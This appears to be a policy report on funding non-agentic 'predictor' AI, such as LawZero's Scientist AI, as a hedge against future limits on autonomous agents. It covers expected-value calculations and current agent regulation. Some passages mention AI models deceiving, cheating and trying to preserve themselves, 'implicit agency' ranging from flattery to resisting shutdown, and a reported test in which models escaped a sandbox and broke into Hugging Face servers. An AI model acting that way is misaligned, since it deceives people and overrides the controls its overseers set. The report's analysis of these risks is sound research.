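# Non-agentic AI research as a hedge against restrictions on autonomous agents

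## What non-agentic AI is and why limits on agents might make it valuable

Non-agentic AI predicts, explains or answers questions without pursuing goals of its own or acting on the world. A few researchers are trying to build powerful systems of this kind. Most of the industry is building autonomous agents, which take a goal, plan, and carry out many steps towards it without a person approving each one. Anyone who funds or staffs AI research, such as a foundation, science ministry or company, has to decide how much to put into non-agentic AI. One argument for supporting it is that a serious incident, a law or an international agreement may later limit autonomous agents, and a usable alternative should exist by then.

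Non-agentic AI research has far less money behind it than commercial AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that develops non-agentic AI, in June 2025. It had by then raised nearly $30 million, TIME reported, while the large technology companies had spent roughly $200 billion on AI the year before. That is about one dollar for every 6,700, though the comparison is loose because it sets LawZero's total funding against one year's spending on all kinds of AI. Commercial demand drives much of that spending. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, a talk at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Bengio attributed the rapid growth in agents' abilities partly to the commercial value of automating human tasks. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) reports that agents can already work together on complex tasks through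 exchanges that last hours or days.

In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio wrote that he founded the organization in response to evidence that leading models deceive, cheat, hack and try to preserve themselves. Expected regulation was not his reason. A funder need not share his worry to find the hedging argument persuasive, because the argument depends much more on what governments may do about agents than on whether their fears are correct.

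### One task done three ways

Suppose a hospital laboratory wants to find an existing drug that might slow scarring in diseased lungs.

An autonomous agent given that goal and a budget searches the literature, narrows several hundred drugs to five and writes a test protocol. It then orders the compounds, books time at a contract laboratory, reads the results and decides what to test next, and the researchers may see nothing until the end.

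An assistant can do all the same work, but it stops for approval before each step. It proposes a search, then a shortlist, and places the order only after somebody approves it.

A predictor only answers questions. A researcher might ask it how likely a particular drug, at a particular dose, is to reduce scarring within twelve weeks. It returns a probability, perhaps 0.3, with an account of the causes behind the estimate. The researcher decides which questions to ask, orders the compound and runs the experiment.

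*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses "agent" to mean a system that observes its environment and acts in it to achieve goals. The autonomous system and the assistant are both agents by this definition, but they differ in autonomy, the extent to which a system proceeds without a person's approval. The predictor is the only non-agentic system of the three.

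Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions lowers its autonomy but does not make it non-agentic, because it still has its goal. The assistant in the laboratory still works towards finding a drug, and it chooses which papers and which shortlist to show the person who approves. That person can check a proposal only as far as they understand it. The distinction between less autonomous and non-agentic systems matters for funding because assistants of this sort already exist. If a government banned autonomous agents tomorrow, most users would turn to existing models with their autonomy removed. A purpose-built predictor is worth paying for only if it is better in some respect than this fallback, which would be available without any special research.

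### Agency as a matter of degree

Few real systems are entirely agentic or entirely non-agentic. Bengio and colleagues describe agency as depending on affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, and a system can have more or less of each.

Affordances are the actions open to a system. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later overview from LawZero, gives examples ordered from fewest affordances to most. A weighing scale has almost none, because it can only show a number. A chess-playing robot can move the pieces in front of it, and a language model connected to the internet can write to people, search databases and run programs. Bengio and colleagues give the limiting case of a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but cannot move and so has no affordances, however intelligent they are.

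Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal, and to favour behaviour that brings about the preferred outcome. A chess engine has it because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that sorts scans into healthy and diseased may or may not have it, depending on how it is trained. If its training scores it only on how much probability it gave to the right answers, it has no preference about what the scans show. If its designers give one category double weight, it does have a preference, because its answers now lean further towards that category than the evidence supports.

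Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. It counts as a pillar of agency because a system that understands more can choose its actions more precisely.

A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three pillars. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that removing any one of them would be enough to deal with most kinds of loss-of-control risk. A year later, Fornasiere and colleagues made the more cautious claim that removing one pillar "substantially reduces the associated risks". Scientist AI, the non-agentic design that LawZero is developing, restricts two pillars for redundancy. It is meant to have no goals and almost no affordances, but to be as intelligent as its makers can manage. In outline, one part proposes explanations of the data and another estimates how probable they are. Another way to reduce agency is to keep the goals and narrow the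 intelligence, as engineers do with a system that can only drive a car.

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) divides the subject differently and deliberately leaves out intelligence. It proposes three measures. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks. Independent operation is how far it acts on its own assumptions when it could ask a person, which is close to autonomy as defined above. Goal persistence is how persistently it tries new strategies when its first attempts fail. A regulator who used these measures could restrict agents without limiting how capable a predictor may become, whereas a rule that treats intelligence as part of the danger might restrict capable predictors too.

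Ordinary chatbots show why the boundary is hard to draw. A language model first learns to predict human text, and according to Bengio and colleagues, it has no goals at that stage. Further training, in which people reward the answers they like, usually gives it some. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* argues that the problem also arises in the first stage, because people write to get things, and a model that learns to imitate their writing also learns what it is to pursue a goal. LawZero uses the term "implicit agency" for goal-seeking that nobody asked for and that may not show in a model's answers. It can be as mild as flattery or as serious as resistance to being shut down. A chatbot without tools has few affordances but may still have goals, which is the main technical reason to think that the fallback and a purpose-built predictor are different products.

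Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone can turn the predictor into an agent by writing a program that repeatedly asks it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carries out the answer and feeds back the result. Whether a system is non-agentic therefore depends on the model, the software around it and the people using it. LawZero proposes using another copy of the system to screen questions and answers for likely harm, together with legal controls on access.

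The LessWrong post *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* goes further. It endorses the three pillars as a way to describe risky systems but argues that enough intelligence can trivially lead to the other two. If so, a very capable predictor would not remain only a predictor for long. LawZero's answer is to train the probability estimator without any feedback about how its predictions affect the world, so that training cannot teach it to favour some outcomes over others. Fornasiere and colleagues concede that one step in this approach is still an open problem, namely getting accurate answers about what would have happened had the system given a different prediction. The post's objection is strongest for systems far more capable than people, and weaker for a predictor that estimates drug responses for a hospital.

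### What a hedge is

A hedge is something a person pays for now because it will be most useful if the main plan fails. For example, a farmer who grows maize with river water might sow a few fields with sorghum, which needs less water, in case the authorities cut the water allowance. In a normal year, those fields earn somewhat less than maize would have, but they still produce a crop if the cut comes.

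Insurance against a water cut, by contrast, would pay out money, which helps only when what the farmer needs is for sale. If every farm in the valley loses its maize in the same summer, animal feed is scarce, and farmers may not find enough for their cattle even with the payout. A sudden limit on agents would put their users in a similar position. A hospital could receive full compensation for the agent it had to switch off and still be unable to buy a trustworthy predictor, because nobody had built one.

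A funder can support non-agentic AI as a hedge against limits on agents while thinking those limits improbable, and even while campaigning against them. A funder who puts the chance of serious limits at one in ten, and hopes they never arrive, may still have good reason to pay for an alternative. Putting the whole budget into non-agentic AI would be a bet that limits will come, and would require thinking them likely. How much to spend on the hedge depends partly on what the alternative is worth if agents are not restricted.

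### The argument in four premises

The case for non-agentic research as a hedge runs as follows.

1. A law, an international agreement or the reaction to a serious incident may limit what autonomous agents can do.
2. Under such a limit, a good non-agentic system would be worth more than it is while agents are freely available.
3. Building such a system, and testing it until people can rely on it, takes time.
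4. Work done now would make the system ready sooner, or make it better, than work that begins once the limit is in force or close.

If all four hold, research done now has some value that arises only if governments restrict agents. This hedging value is roughly the chance of a restriction multiplied by what the research would then add to the fallback. The argument shows only that this value is above zero, not that it is large or that funding the research would do more good than spending the money elsewhere.

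The argument needs only a serious chance that agents will be restricted, which is its easiest part to accept. It is harder to show that a restriction would make the predictor more valuable. Without agents, the laboratory would still have its assistant, so the predictor would gain value only if the assistant were also unlawful or the laboratory had reason to trust the predictor's estimates more. The restriction must also leave the predictor legal. A rule against large models in general would cover the predictor as well as agents, so the predictor could not serve as a hedge.

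One of the two claims about timing can be true without the other. A system might need five years of work, and it could still be sensible to wait if later tools will cut that work to one year, or if today's methods will be obsolete by the time anyone needs the system. Delay would plausibly do more harm to LawZero's long-term work than to its short-term work, because the long-term work has no existing product to start from. The short-term product is a guardrail, a system that estimates whether another AI's proposed action is harmful and can block it, which LawZero plans to make by adjusting an existing model. The long-term aim is a predictor trained from scratch by a new method.

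### Where the argument came from

In February 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote of hedging their bets against uncertainty about when agents will become powerful enough to escape human control. They proposed pursuing quick, modest safety measures and slow, ambitious ones in parallel, and having the best available result ready at any moment, which they call "anytime preparedness". Unlike the hedge this report considers, theirs would apply even if no government ever restricted agents.

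The version that depends on restrictions appeared two months later, in a discussion on LessWrong. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, opened it with a list of priorities. The first was safer technology that the leading laboratories could switch to, which he thought would also make it easier for them to heed warning signs. The second was to remove agency from AI systems, for example by no longer training them with rewards over long chains of action. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that anyone could make a safer kind of AI competitive enough. Another commenter asked for an example of humanity deliberately steering towards a safer but much less competitive technology. The commenter considered solar power the best candidate, but suspected that market forces deserved more credit than policy.

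One participant in the discussion answered with the history of environmental and safety rules. The participant suggested that in some markets, a few people see early that governments will regulate a popular product away, and they work on a safer version in the meantime. Similarly, dangerous forms of AI may prove harder to oversee, or governments may regulate them, and the participant thought there should be efforts ready to take advantage of that.

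This reply lowers the standard that a safer system has to meet. Greenblatt's doubt was about open competition, where a predictor has to match agents that can do the whole job. If the law restricts agents, the predictor only has to beat the systems that remain legal. How much this helps depends on enforcement. Another commenter objected that general-purpose models are so easy to turn into agents that the whole world would never comply with a ban. If many firms or countries broke the rules, those that obeyed would still be competing against agents, and Greenblatt's doubt would apply again.

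## How to calculate the hedging value

A funder can calculate the hedging value by considering a few future scenarios and estimating the benefit of non-agentic research in each.

Over the next ten years, say, governments may leave agents essentially free. They may impose a partial restriction, which limits agents in one sector, for one type of action or above one level of autonomy. Or at least one major AI power may impose a broad restriction, which halts or sharply limits agents across most uses. Write p(s) for the probability of world s, so that the three probabilities add up to 1. Write d(s) for the difference the research makes in that world, meaning the benefit people get if the funder pays for it minus the benefit they get otherwise. Then:

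Expected value = p(none) × d(none) + p(partial) × d(partial) + p(broad) × d(broad)

The last two terms together are the hedging value, and the hedge share is the hedging value divided by the whole sum.

The unit can be money, years of healthy life or anything else, as long as it is the same in every world. Each d has to account for the chance of failure, so a programme with a one-in-four chance of producing a system worth 40 units under a restriction has a d of 10 in that world. The value of d also depends on how many years sooner the research makes a system ready.

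### An example with two worlds

This example combines the partial and broad restrictions into a single "restricted" world with a probability of 0.2. Suppose the research is worth 10 units in that world and 1 unit if agents are unrestricted. The restricted world contributes 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 and the unrestricted world 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The expected value is 2.8, and the hedge share is 2.0 / 2.8, or 71%.

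In this example, most of the research's expected value comes from the case where agents are restricted, because the research does ten times as much good in that case and the case is only four times less likely than no restriction. In general, the restricted case accounts for more than half the expected value whenever the ratio between the two benefits is larger than the odds against a restriction. With a ratio of ten to one, this is true whenever the probability of a restriction is above 1 in 11, or about 9%.

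The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | p(restricted) | d if restricted | d if not | Expected value | Hedge share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 10 | 1 | 2.8 | 71% |
| Restriction less likely | 0.05 | 10 | 1 | 1.45 | 34% |
| Restriction more likely | 0.4 | 10 | 1 | 4.6 | 87% |
| Less useful if restricted | 0.2 | 3 | 1 | 1.4 | 43% |
| Useless if not restricted | 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 100% |
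| More useful if not restricted | 0.2 | 10 | 5 | 6.0 | 33% |

The project with a hedge share of 100% is worth a third as much as the one with a share of 33%. If the same money would bring 4 units elsewhere, the funder should fund only the second. The hedge share measures how much the case for the research depends on a forecast about governments, so a high share is no evidence that the research is worth its cost. If the funder halves the probability of a restriction to 0.1, the original project's value falls by about a third, from 2.8 to 1.9, while the value of the project in the last row falls only from 6.0 to 5.5.

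The hedge share stops being useful if the research does net harm in one of the worlds, for instance by drawing scientists away from better work. If d is −1 when agents are free, the expected value is 1.2 and the hedge share is 167%. In such cases, the separate terms are more informative than the share.

### What climate economics adds

Climate economists have studied a similar problem for decades. *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (2015) quotes Schneider, who testified to a US congressional committee in 1989 that spending on climate mitigation was like buying insurance. Power companies face an especially similar problem. A power plant runs for 40 years or more, and its owners must choose between cheap fossil fuel and more expensive clean generation before they know how strictly governments will limit carbon.

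Morris, Srikrishnan and colleagues modelled this choice for the United States in *Hedging Strategies*. A planner first decides what share of new generation should come from non-carbon sources, which start out 50% more expensive than conventional ones. The planner learns the cap on emissions from electricity only afterwards, and it can be anything from no cap to a 40% cut. The average is always a 20% cut, but the spread around it varies. The best non-carbon share is 5% when most of the probability lies near the average and 29% when the extremes are most likely.

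When all caps are equally likely, a planner who treats the average cap as certain builds 5% non-carbon generation instead of the optimal 20%, which raises the expected cost of the policy by 35%. Across the cases Morris and colleagues tried, the increase ranged from 15% to 53%. Ignoring future caps cost 64% to 109% more than the best plan. Preparing as if the strictest cap were certain cost 23% to 69% more, so a planner can also hedge too much.

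It is easy to make the same mistake with agents by treating a one-in-five chance of a ban as a certain rule one-fifth as severe. Under the mild rule, hospitals might keep their agents and fill in a few more forms, and a predictor would add nothing. A funder should estimate d for each possible restriction and then average the estimates, weighted by probability. The 10 in the example could be the average of a benefit of 2 under partial restrictions, if those make up three-quarters of the restricted cases, and 34 under broad ones.

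Early investment was worthwhile in this model largely because clean power could not expand quickly later. The results above assume that clean power's share of new generation can rise by at most 30 percentage points from one stage to the next. When the limit was 70 points, the best early share fell to 5%, regardless of how uncertain the cap was. Similarly, the hedging value of starting now would shrink if developers could build a reliable predictor within months of a ban.

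Preparing too little also led to larger losses than preparing too much. A planner who prepared as little as possible and then faced the strictest cap lost 0.9% of national consumption and left $10 trillion of fossil-fuel plant idle. One who prepared heavily and then faced no cap lost only 0.2%, because clean plants are cheap to run once built. Non-agentic AI may not share this advantage. A wind farm sells the same electricity as a coal plant, whereas a hospital with a good agent may have little use for a non-agentic predictor. Morris and colleagues warn that their model is stylized and that readers should treat its numbers with caution. The model also concerns building plants rather than doing research.

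In the model in Fischer and Sterner's *Climate Policy, Prudence, and the Role of Technological Innovation*, research on a technology has some value as long as there is some chance that people will use it. Greater uncertainty about climate targets generally favours technologies that people need only in extreme cases, but there are exceptions. In one example, a technology that roughly represents solar power becomes worth using only when the required cuts reach 400 billion tons, and it can supply at most 300 billion tons of them. If the expected target is 400 billion tons, more uncertainty raises the best research budget for the technology. If the expected target is 620 billion tons, more uncertainty lowers that budget, because the technology reaches its limit in more of the possible futures. Likewise, uncertainty about regulation adds to the value of research on a predictor only if it adds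 futures in which people would use the predictor.

Ignoring uncertainty can make research look better or worse than it is. Bistline (2016), *Energy technology R&D portfolio management*, found that valuing research as if the future were known probably overstates the expected value of success and understates the hedging potential. These errors partly offset each other, and a funder cannot tell in advance which is larger.

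### Why funders spread their money

The formula gives a unit of benefit the same value in every world, which suits a risk-neutral funder, who cares only about the average benefit. A risk-averse funder would accept a lower average for a smaller chance of a very bad result.

Suppose a foundation's existing grants all depend on agents. They bring 100 units if agents stay free and 20 if governments restrict them. The foundation can add the predictor research from the example, or another agent project that brings 3.5 units if agents are free and nothing otherwise. Each adds 2.8 units on average, so a risk-neutral foundation would be indifferent. But only the predictor helps if agents are restricted, raising the total from 20 to 30. A common way to model risk aversion is to assume that the foundation values every doubling of its total equally. It would then consider its existing grants as good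 as a guaranteed 72.5 units. Adding the agent project raises that figure to 74.5, while adding the predictor raises it to 79.2, a gain more than three times as large. Grubler and Fuss review energy studies that use portfolio theory in this way to measure what a risk-averse decision-maker gains from a mix of technologies.

It is less clear that philanthropists should be risk-averse, since a small donor's gains and losses may hardly matter beside everyone else's. *Risk aversion and investment for altruists* argues, however, that donors' fortunes tend to rise and fall together, so a donor's risk aversion should depend on how fast returns diminish across the whole cause. It adds that money does more good in some worlds than in others. For example, a foundation with its endowment in AI shares could be short of money after a ban on agents, just when predictors were most useful.

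Even a risk-neutral funder has reason to diversify if each extra grant does less good than the one before. Suppose the first $10 million for predictors brings 2.8 units, the next 1.6 and the next 0.9, while successive grants of the same size for agent safety bring 2.5, 2.0 and 1.5. With $30 million, the best plan is one grant for predictors and two for agent safety, which brings 7.3 units, compared with 5.3 from funding only predictors and 6.0 from funding only agent safety. Tomasik (2013) argues that donors need not diversify among large charities that can readily absorb more money, but should diversify among small start-ups, where returns diminish sooner and donors learn from backing several projects. *Worldview diversification*, an essay from a large grantmaker, also gives rapidly diminishing returns as a reason to support several causes.

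The value of the next grant matters more than the average. A second predictor grant adds 1.6 units, less than the 2.0 from a second agent-safety grant, even though the first two predictor grants average 2.2. LawZero already has funding, so the relevant d is what further money would add.

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) shows how researchers can make this mistake collectively. In its model, two technologies compete and nobody knows whether either is harmful. Scientists go where the average return is highest, so too many join the leading technology. Each one who switches reduces the other technology's chance of success by more than they improve the leader's. *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"* (Kortum, 2012) describes a related problem with electric cars. A firm that improves them before a mass market exists earns little now, and by the time the market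 arrives someone has probably invented something better. This suggests that companies will leave early work on predictors to philanthropists and governments. It also suggests that some of the work will be out of date before anyone needs it, which lowers d.

A funder has to ask how likely the assumption behind a line of research is to hold and how much the research would achieve if it does. The Future of Life Institute's *Portfolio approach to AI safety research* (2017) calls a line of research worthwhile if it helps to cover reasonable assumptions that other groups have left unexplored, but neglect alone does not justify a grant.

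Gans also gives an argument against diversifying. Improving the leading technology can itself be insurance, because it may become good enough to be worth using despite its harms. If harm is as likely as not and would be modest, the best plan can assign even more scientists to the leading technology than the market does. For AI, that would mean making agents safer and more useful. Such work protects against harm from agents, but it would not help the hospital under a law that bans agents however good they are. It is an alternative to predictors as a hedge only if regulators would exempt safer agents or refrain from restricting them.

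### Three common errors

Comparing the research with nothing, rather than with the best fallback, overstates its hedging value. Suppose that under a restriction the hospital laboratory would get 50 units from a purpose-built predictor and 40 from existing models that need approval at each step. The research adds 10. Entering 50 instead would raise the expected value in the two-world example from 2.8 to 10.8. *Decision Frameworks and the investment in R&D* (Baker, Olaleye and Aleluia Reis, 2015) makes the same point about energy, where a large fall in a technology's cost may matter little if cheaper alternatives exist. In one survey used in the paper, experts expected the greatest improvement from carbon capture, yet the best portfolio based on that survey always gave it the lowest level of funding.

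A guardrail that blocks harmful actions may be useful whether or not governments restrict agents. If it is worth 1 unit without a restriction and 10 units with one, and a restriction has a 20% chance, its expected value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10, or 2.8. Counting the everyday benefit of 1 in all cases and then adding 0.2 × 10 would give 3.0, which is too high because the 10 already includes everything the research does under a restriction. The funder can also reach 2.8 by counting 1 unit in all cases and adding 0.2 × 9 for the extra benefit under a restriction. If restrictions became impossible, the value would lose that extra 1.8, or 64%. This is slightly less than the hedge share of 71%, because the research would still provide its everyday benefit in the cases that would have been restricted.

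The probability of restriction, p(restricted), should cover only rules that would stop people from using agents for work they would otherwise give to agents. A law that makes developers publish safety plans or label generated pictures doesn't limit what agents can do. If a funder instead uses the chance that some new AI law will pass, say 60%, this inflates the expected value to 6.4 and the hedge share to 94%.

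## Limits on agents by sector and by type of action

Most limits on autonomous agents so far are partial. California keeps one company's driverless cars off its freeways. Utah requires doctors to check the work of an AI that prescribes acne creams, and a Chinese industry association tells its members to use safeguards such as spending limits when agents make payments. More rules of this kind are likely, because regulators already have the authority to write them and the governments of both leading AI powers want people to use agents widely. But such rules often allow an agent as long as a person checks its work, so they may add little to the value of a non-agentic predictor.

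### What a limit can attach to

The simplest rules limit agents in a whole sector, such as medicine, banking or road transport. A sector usually already has a regulator with permits, inspectors and penalties, so limiting agents there requires no new institution. A rule can also cover only part of a sector, such as one class of drugs or one type of road.

Other rules limit an agent's permissions, mainly its access to money, networks, and credentials (the passwords and keys that open other systems), and its ability to run code. Such a rule can apply in every sector at once. For example, an agent without payment credentials cannot buy anything, whether it works for a hospital or a shop.

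A regulator can also leave an agent's permissions unchanged but require a person to approve its actions in advance, review them afterwards or check a sample. The rule may cover every step or only those with serious consequences. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels of autonomy and treats the choice among them as a design decision separate from the agent's capability.

Finally, a rule can limit how long an agent runs unattended or the scale of its operations, for example by capping its number of customers or transactions.

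A ban on agents in medical research would stop the hospital laboratory's drug-finding agent altogether. A ban on spending by agents would only stop it from ordering compounds and booking the contract laboratory. An approval rule would turn it into an assistant that stops for approval before each step. A 24-hour cap on unattended running would make almost no difference if a researcher already checked on it every day.

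### Limits already in force or agreed

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted the permit of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, barring it from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On November 5, three Waymo cars had driven into a closed construction zone near Burlingame. On November 6, another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. Waymo had already made corrections after similar incidents in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The DMV will lift the restriction when Waymo proves that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

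This restriction is narrow. Waymo's cars still carry passengers on California's city streets, and other companies are expanding on American highways. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, plans to add 200 by the end of 2026 (Land Line, *California to Waymo*, 2026). The order also led Waymo to pause freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. However, Waymo kept testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel (Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026).

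The California DMV barred Waymo from freeways over one recurring fault, despite the company's good average safety record. An analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) showed that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, and the company said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. Forecasts of limits on agents should therefore consider conspicuous failures as well as overall accident rates.

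Utah has moved in the opposite direction by waiving, for one product, the rule that only doctors and some other licensed clinicians can prescribe drugs. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes the product, an app from Nolla Health that can choose among eight acne creams and gels. The pilot began on October 5, 2026 and runs for a year, with a possible extension of two more. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. For the next 400, the app prescribes without waiting for review, and a physician reviews its decisions weekly. After that, the review covers a monthly sample of at least 10%.

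Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that the pilot is also limited to adults with mild to moderate acne and excludes pregnant patients, among others. Nolla must report harmful reactions to the state within 24 hours, and must also report how often its AI agrees with the reviewing doctors.

Utah's doctors have had some influence on these arrangements. In January 2026 the state let another company, Doctronic, use AI to renew existing prescriptions. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that physicians were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the programme in an April letter to the state's AI office. Utah kept the programme but removed two drugs from its list. Nolla met the board before its own pilot began, and a physician the board chose now oversees the reviews.

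In licensed professions, agents are often restricted by default and allowed only through exceptions. Utah is the first state to make an exception for prescribing, so the old rule still stops AI from prescribing on its own in other states. A funder who counts only new rules would miss these existing limits and the fact that some of them are loosening.

The United States and China have reportedly agreed on a limit for military AI, though with almost no detail. On November 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he ruled out autonomy only for "major" military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written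 statement from the talks contains the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how it will work. An officer who approves an AI's recommendation after a few seconds might satisfy the agreement.

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, a category that includes AI for hiring and credit scoring. The French technology site Clubic describes this duty as supervision by people who can interrupt a system at any time. An agent can therefore comply without human approval of its steps, as long as someone can stop it. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk uses, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duty to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products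 such as medical devices.

On May 8, 2026, three Chinese agencies issued guidance specifically for AI agents, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates in full. The guidance calls for boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorization and those an agent may make alone. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to determine where companies may use agents, and they can require registration, testing and recalls. For office work and entertainment, the agencies rely mostly on companies to assess themselves. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* describes the guidance as supporting an existing plan to spread AI through the economy, with legislation expected to follow.

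Finance already has more specific rules. On August 24, 2026, the Payment and Clearing Association of China, whose members include commercial banks and all the major licensed payment companies, published a pact on payments by agents. Yicai Global's *China’s Payment, Clearing Association Issues Pact to Prevent Risks From Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that members must define what an agent may pay for, verify what the user intended and register each application before launch. Only licensed institutions may run core steps such as settlement. Under current practice, according to Realtid's *Betaljättarnas drag*, a user in China can have an app order an iced coffee at ten every morning but still has to approve the payment.

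Chinese companies have also made voluntary commitments. In November 2026, twenty organizations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, launched a pact, promising to cut agents off automatically if they behave abnormally. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026), the organizations also promised users final control over important matters.

### Are partial restrictions the likeliest kind?

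Regulators can adopt partial restrictions quickly. The DMV acted six days after Waymo's cars entered the construction zone, because it could change a permit without a new law. Partial restrictions are also easy to reverse, which weakens opposition to them. A company that expects to regain its permit by fixing a fault has less reason to fight the regulator than one whose whole product has become illegal.

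Politics also favours limits by sector and type of action. China wants more than 70% of the country to be using new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). Its plan for 2026 to 2030 raises the target to more than 90%, from 40% in 2025. Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook* reports that the same plan promises specific rules for agents. Chinese planners evidently expect regulation and rapid adoption to go together, an approach Geopolitechs sums up as "deploy first, govern along the way". In the United States, VOA quotes President Trump as opposing rules that would "destroy the tremendous potential of this technology". He also called for care with AI, which fits narrow safeguards better than a general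 halt.

Partial restrictions have been common, but we cannot tell from the record how much of the total effect on agents will come from them. Narrow rules are bound to outnumber broad ones, and ten rules about acne creams would affect less work than one national ban on agents.

Governments can also act across many sectors at once. Clubic reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department had two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, withdrawn for several weeks because it considered their safeguards inadequate. The order covered only those models, not agents in general, so it was not a broad restriction in the sense used here. But it applied across sectors, and it came from an administration that opposes heavy regulation.

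Partial restrictions might also add up to a broader one. An office agent that pays invoices, answers patients and screens job applicants could fall under three regulators. If each required approval for every action, the company might drop the agent even though nobody had banned it. Companies can also apply a limit more widely than required, as Waymo did when it stopped driving on freeways in other states.

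Even so, partial restrictions remain more likely than a broad one. Regulators are already adopting them, so new ones are close to certain over the next ten years, though how strict they will be is uncertain.

### Regulating permissions instead of intelligence

Future partial restrictions may depend more on an agent's permissions than on its sector. In September 2026, Gleb Tsipursky, who advises organizations on adopting AI, responded in Common Dreams to a bill that would ban superintelligent AI. He urged Congress to regulate what agents may do as well as how intelligent they are. Under his proposal, an assistant that summarizes memos would face light rules. An agent that can log in to important systems, run code, make purchases or contact outside systems would need limited credentials, detailed logs, a reliable way to shut it down, and human approval for actions with a large effect.

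Tsipursky mainly argues that authority is easier to observe than intelligence. An inspector can find out whether a model has the password to a database, but companies could dispute for years whether it has reached human level. Such rules would also suit non-agentic AI, because a predictor that only returns probabilities needs no credentials or money and would fall in the lightest category however capable it became.

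The usual objection to permission rules is that companies can satisfy them on paper. In a mild example from Utah's pilot, each of Nolla's prescriptions carries a clinician's name even though no person writes it, HealthDay reports. Utah approved this arrangement openly, but a company elsewhere might attach a person's name to meet an approval rule without giving anyone time to check. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, described a similar risk to VOA. He said that without clear limits on which decisions people must make themselves, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

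An agent may also do things that nobody gave it permission to do. In the case that prompted Tsipursky's proposal, a security test in 2026, OpenAI's models were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment. Clubic reports that they found an unknown flaw in a piece of software, got out and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The case is awkward for Tsipursky's argument because an inspector who checked the models' permissions beforehand would have seen that they weren't allowed network access and found nothing wrong.

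An agent's permissions also change after an inspection. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) describes the difficulty of enforcing an agent's authority as systems evolve. A company might approve an agent to read invoices, connect it to a payment system a year later, and never review the original approval.

Engineers can close some of these gaps by building the limits into software that the agent does not control. Deutsche Bank and Ant Digital Technologies (2026) recommend a three-layer design for payments between institutions. In the top layer, the agent reasons and proposes a payment. The middle layer applies fixed rules, and only the bottom layer moves money. The agent can propose any payment but cannot raise its own limit. This works well for payments because a program can compare an amount with a ceiling. It would work less well for a rule against misleading medical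 advice, since no simple program can recognize a misleading sentence.

For a funder, weak and strong permission rules may lead to much the same result, because companies can keep using agents whether they comply only on paper or have engineers who enforce the limits well. A predictor gains most from rules between these extremes, which are strict enough to make agents awkward to use, when no technical fix makes the agents acceptable again.

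### What a predictor would add in two sectors

If Utah ended its pilot's later stages and required a doctor to approve every acne prescription in advance, the simplest response would be to keep the same AI and have a doctor approve each of its choices. A purpose-built predictor would instead estimate how likely each of the eight creams and gels was to clear the patient's skin within twelve weeks and how likely each was to cause irritation, and the doctor would use those estimates to choose one.

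Eight sets of probabilities could help the doctor see how close the second-best treatment came, which a single recommendation hides. A predictor without goals would have no goal that favoured prescribing over doing nothing, whereas an agent might learn such a preference from a company that earns money when patients buy medicine. Doctors would gain most from a predictor built on a different underlying model from the agent's. The World Economic Forum warns that many agents may share one foundation model and therefore the same weaknesses. A second opinion from that model would tend to repeat its errors.

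The gain per patient would still be small. With acne creams, each mistake caught might spare someone a few weeks of redness. But if doctors who approve the agent's choices miss 10 unsuitable prescriptions in every 1,000, and the predictor helps them catch 3 of those, it would prevent 30,000 mistakes across 10 million prescriptions a year. Each catch would prevent far more harm with drugs that have dangerous side effects, but regulators are also slower to let agents prescribe them.

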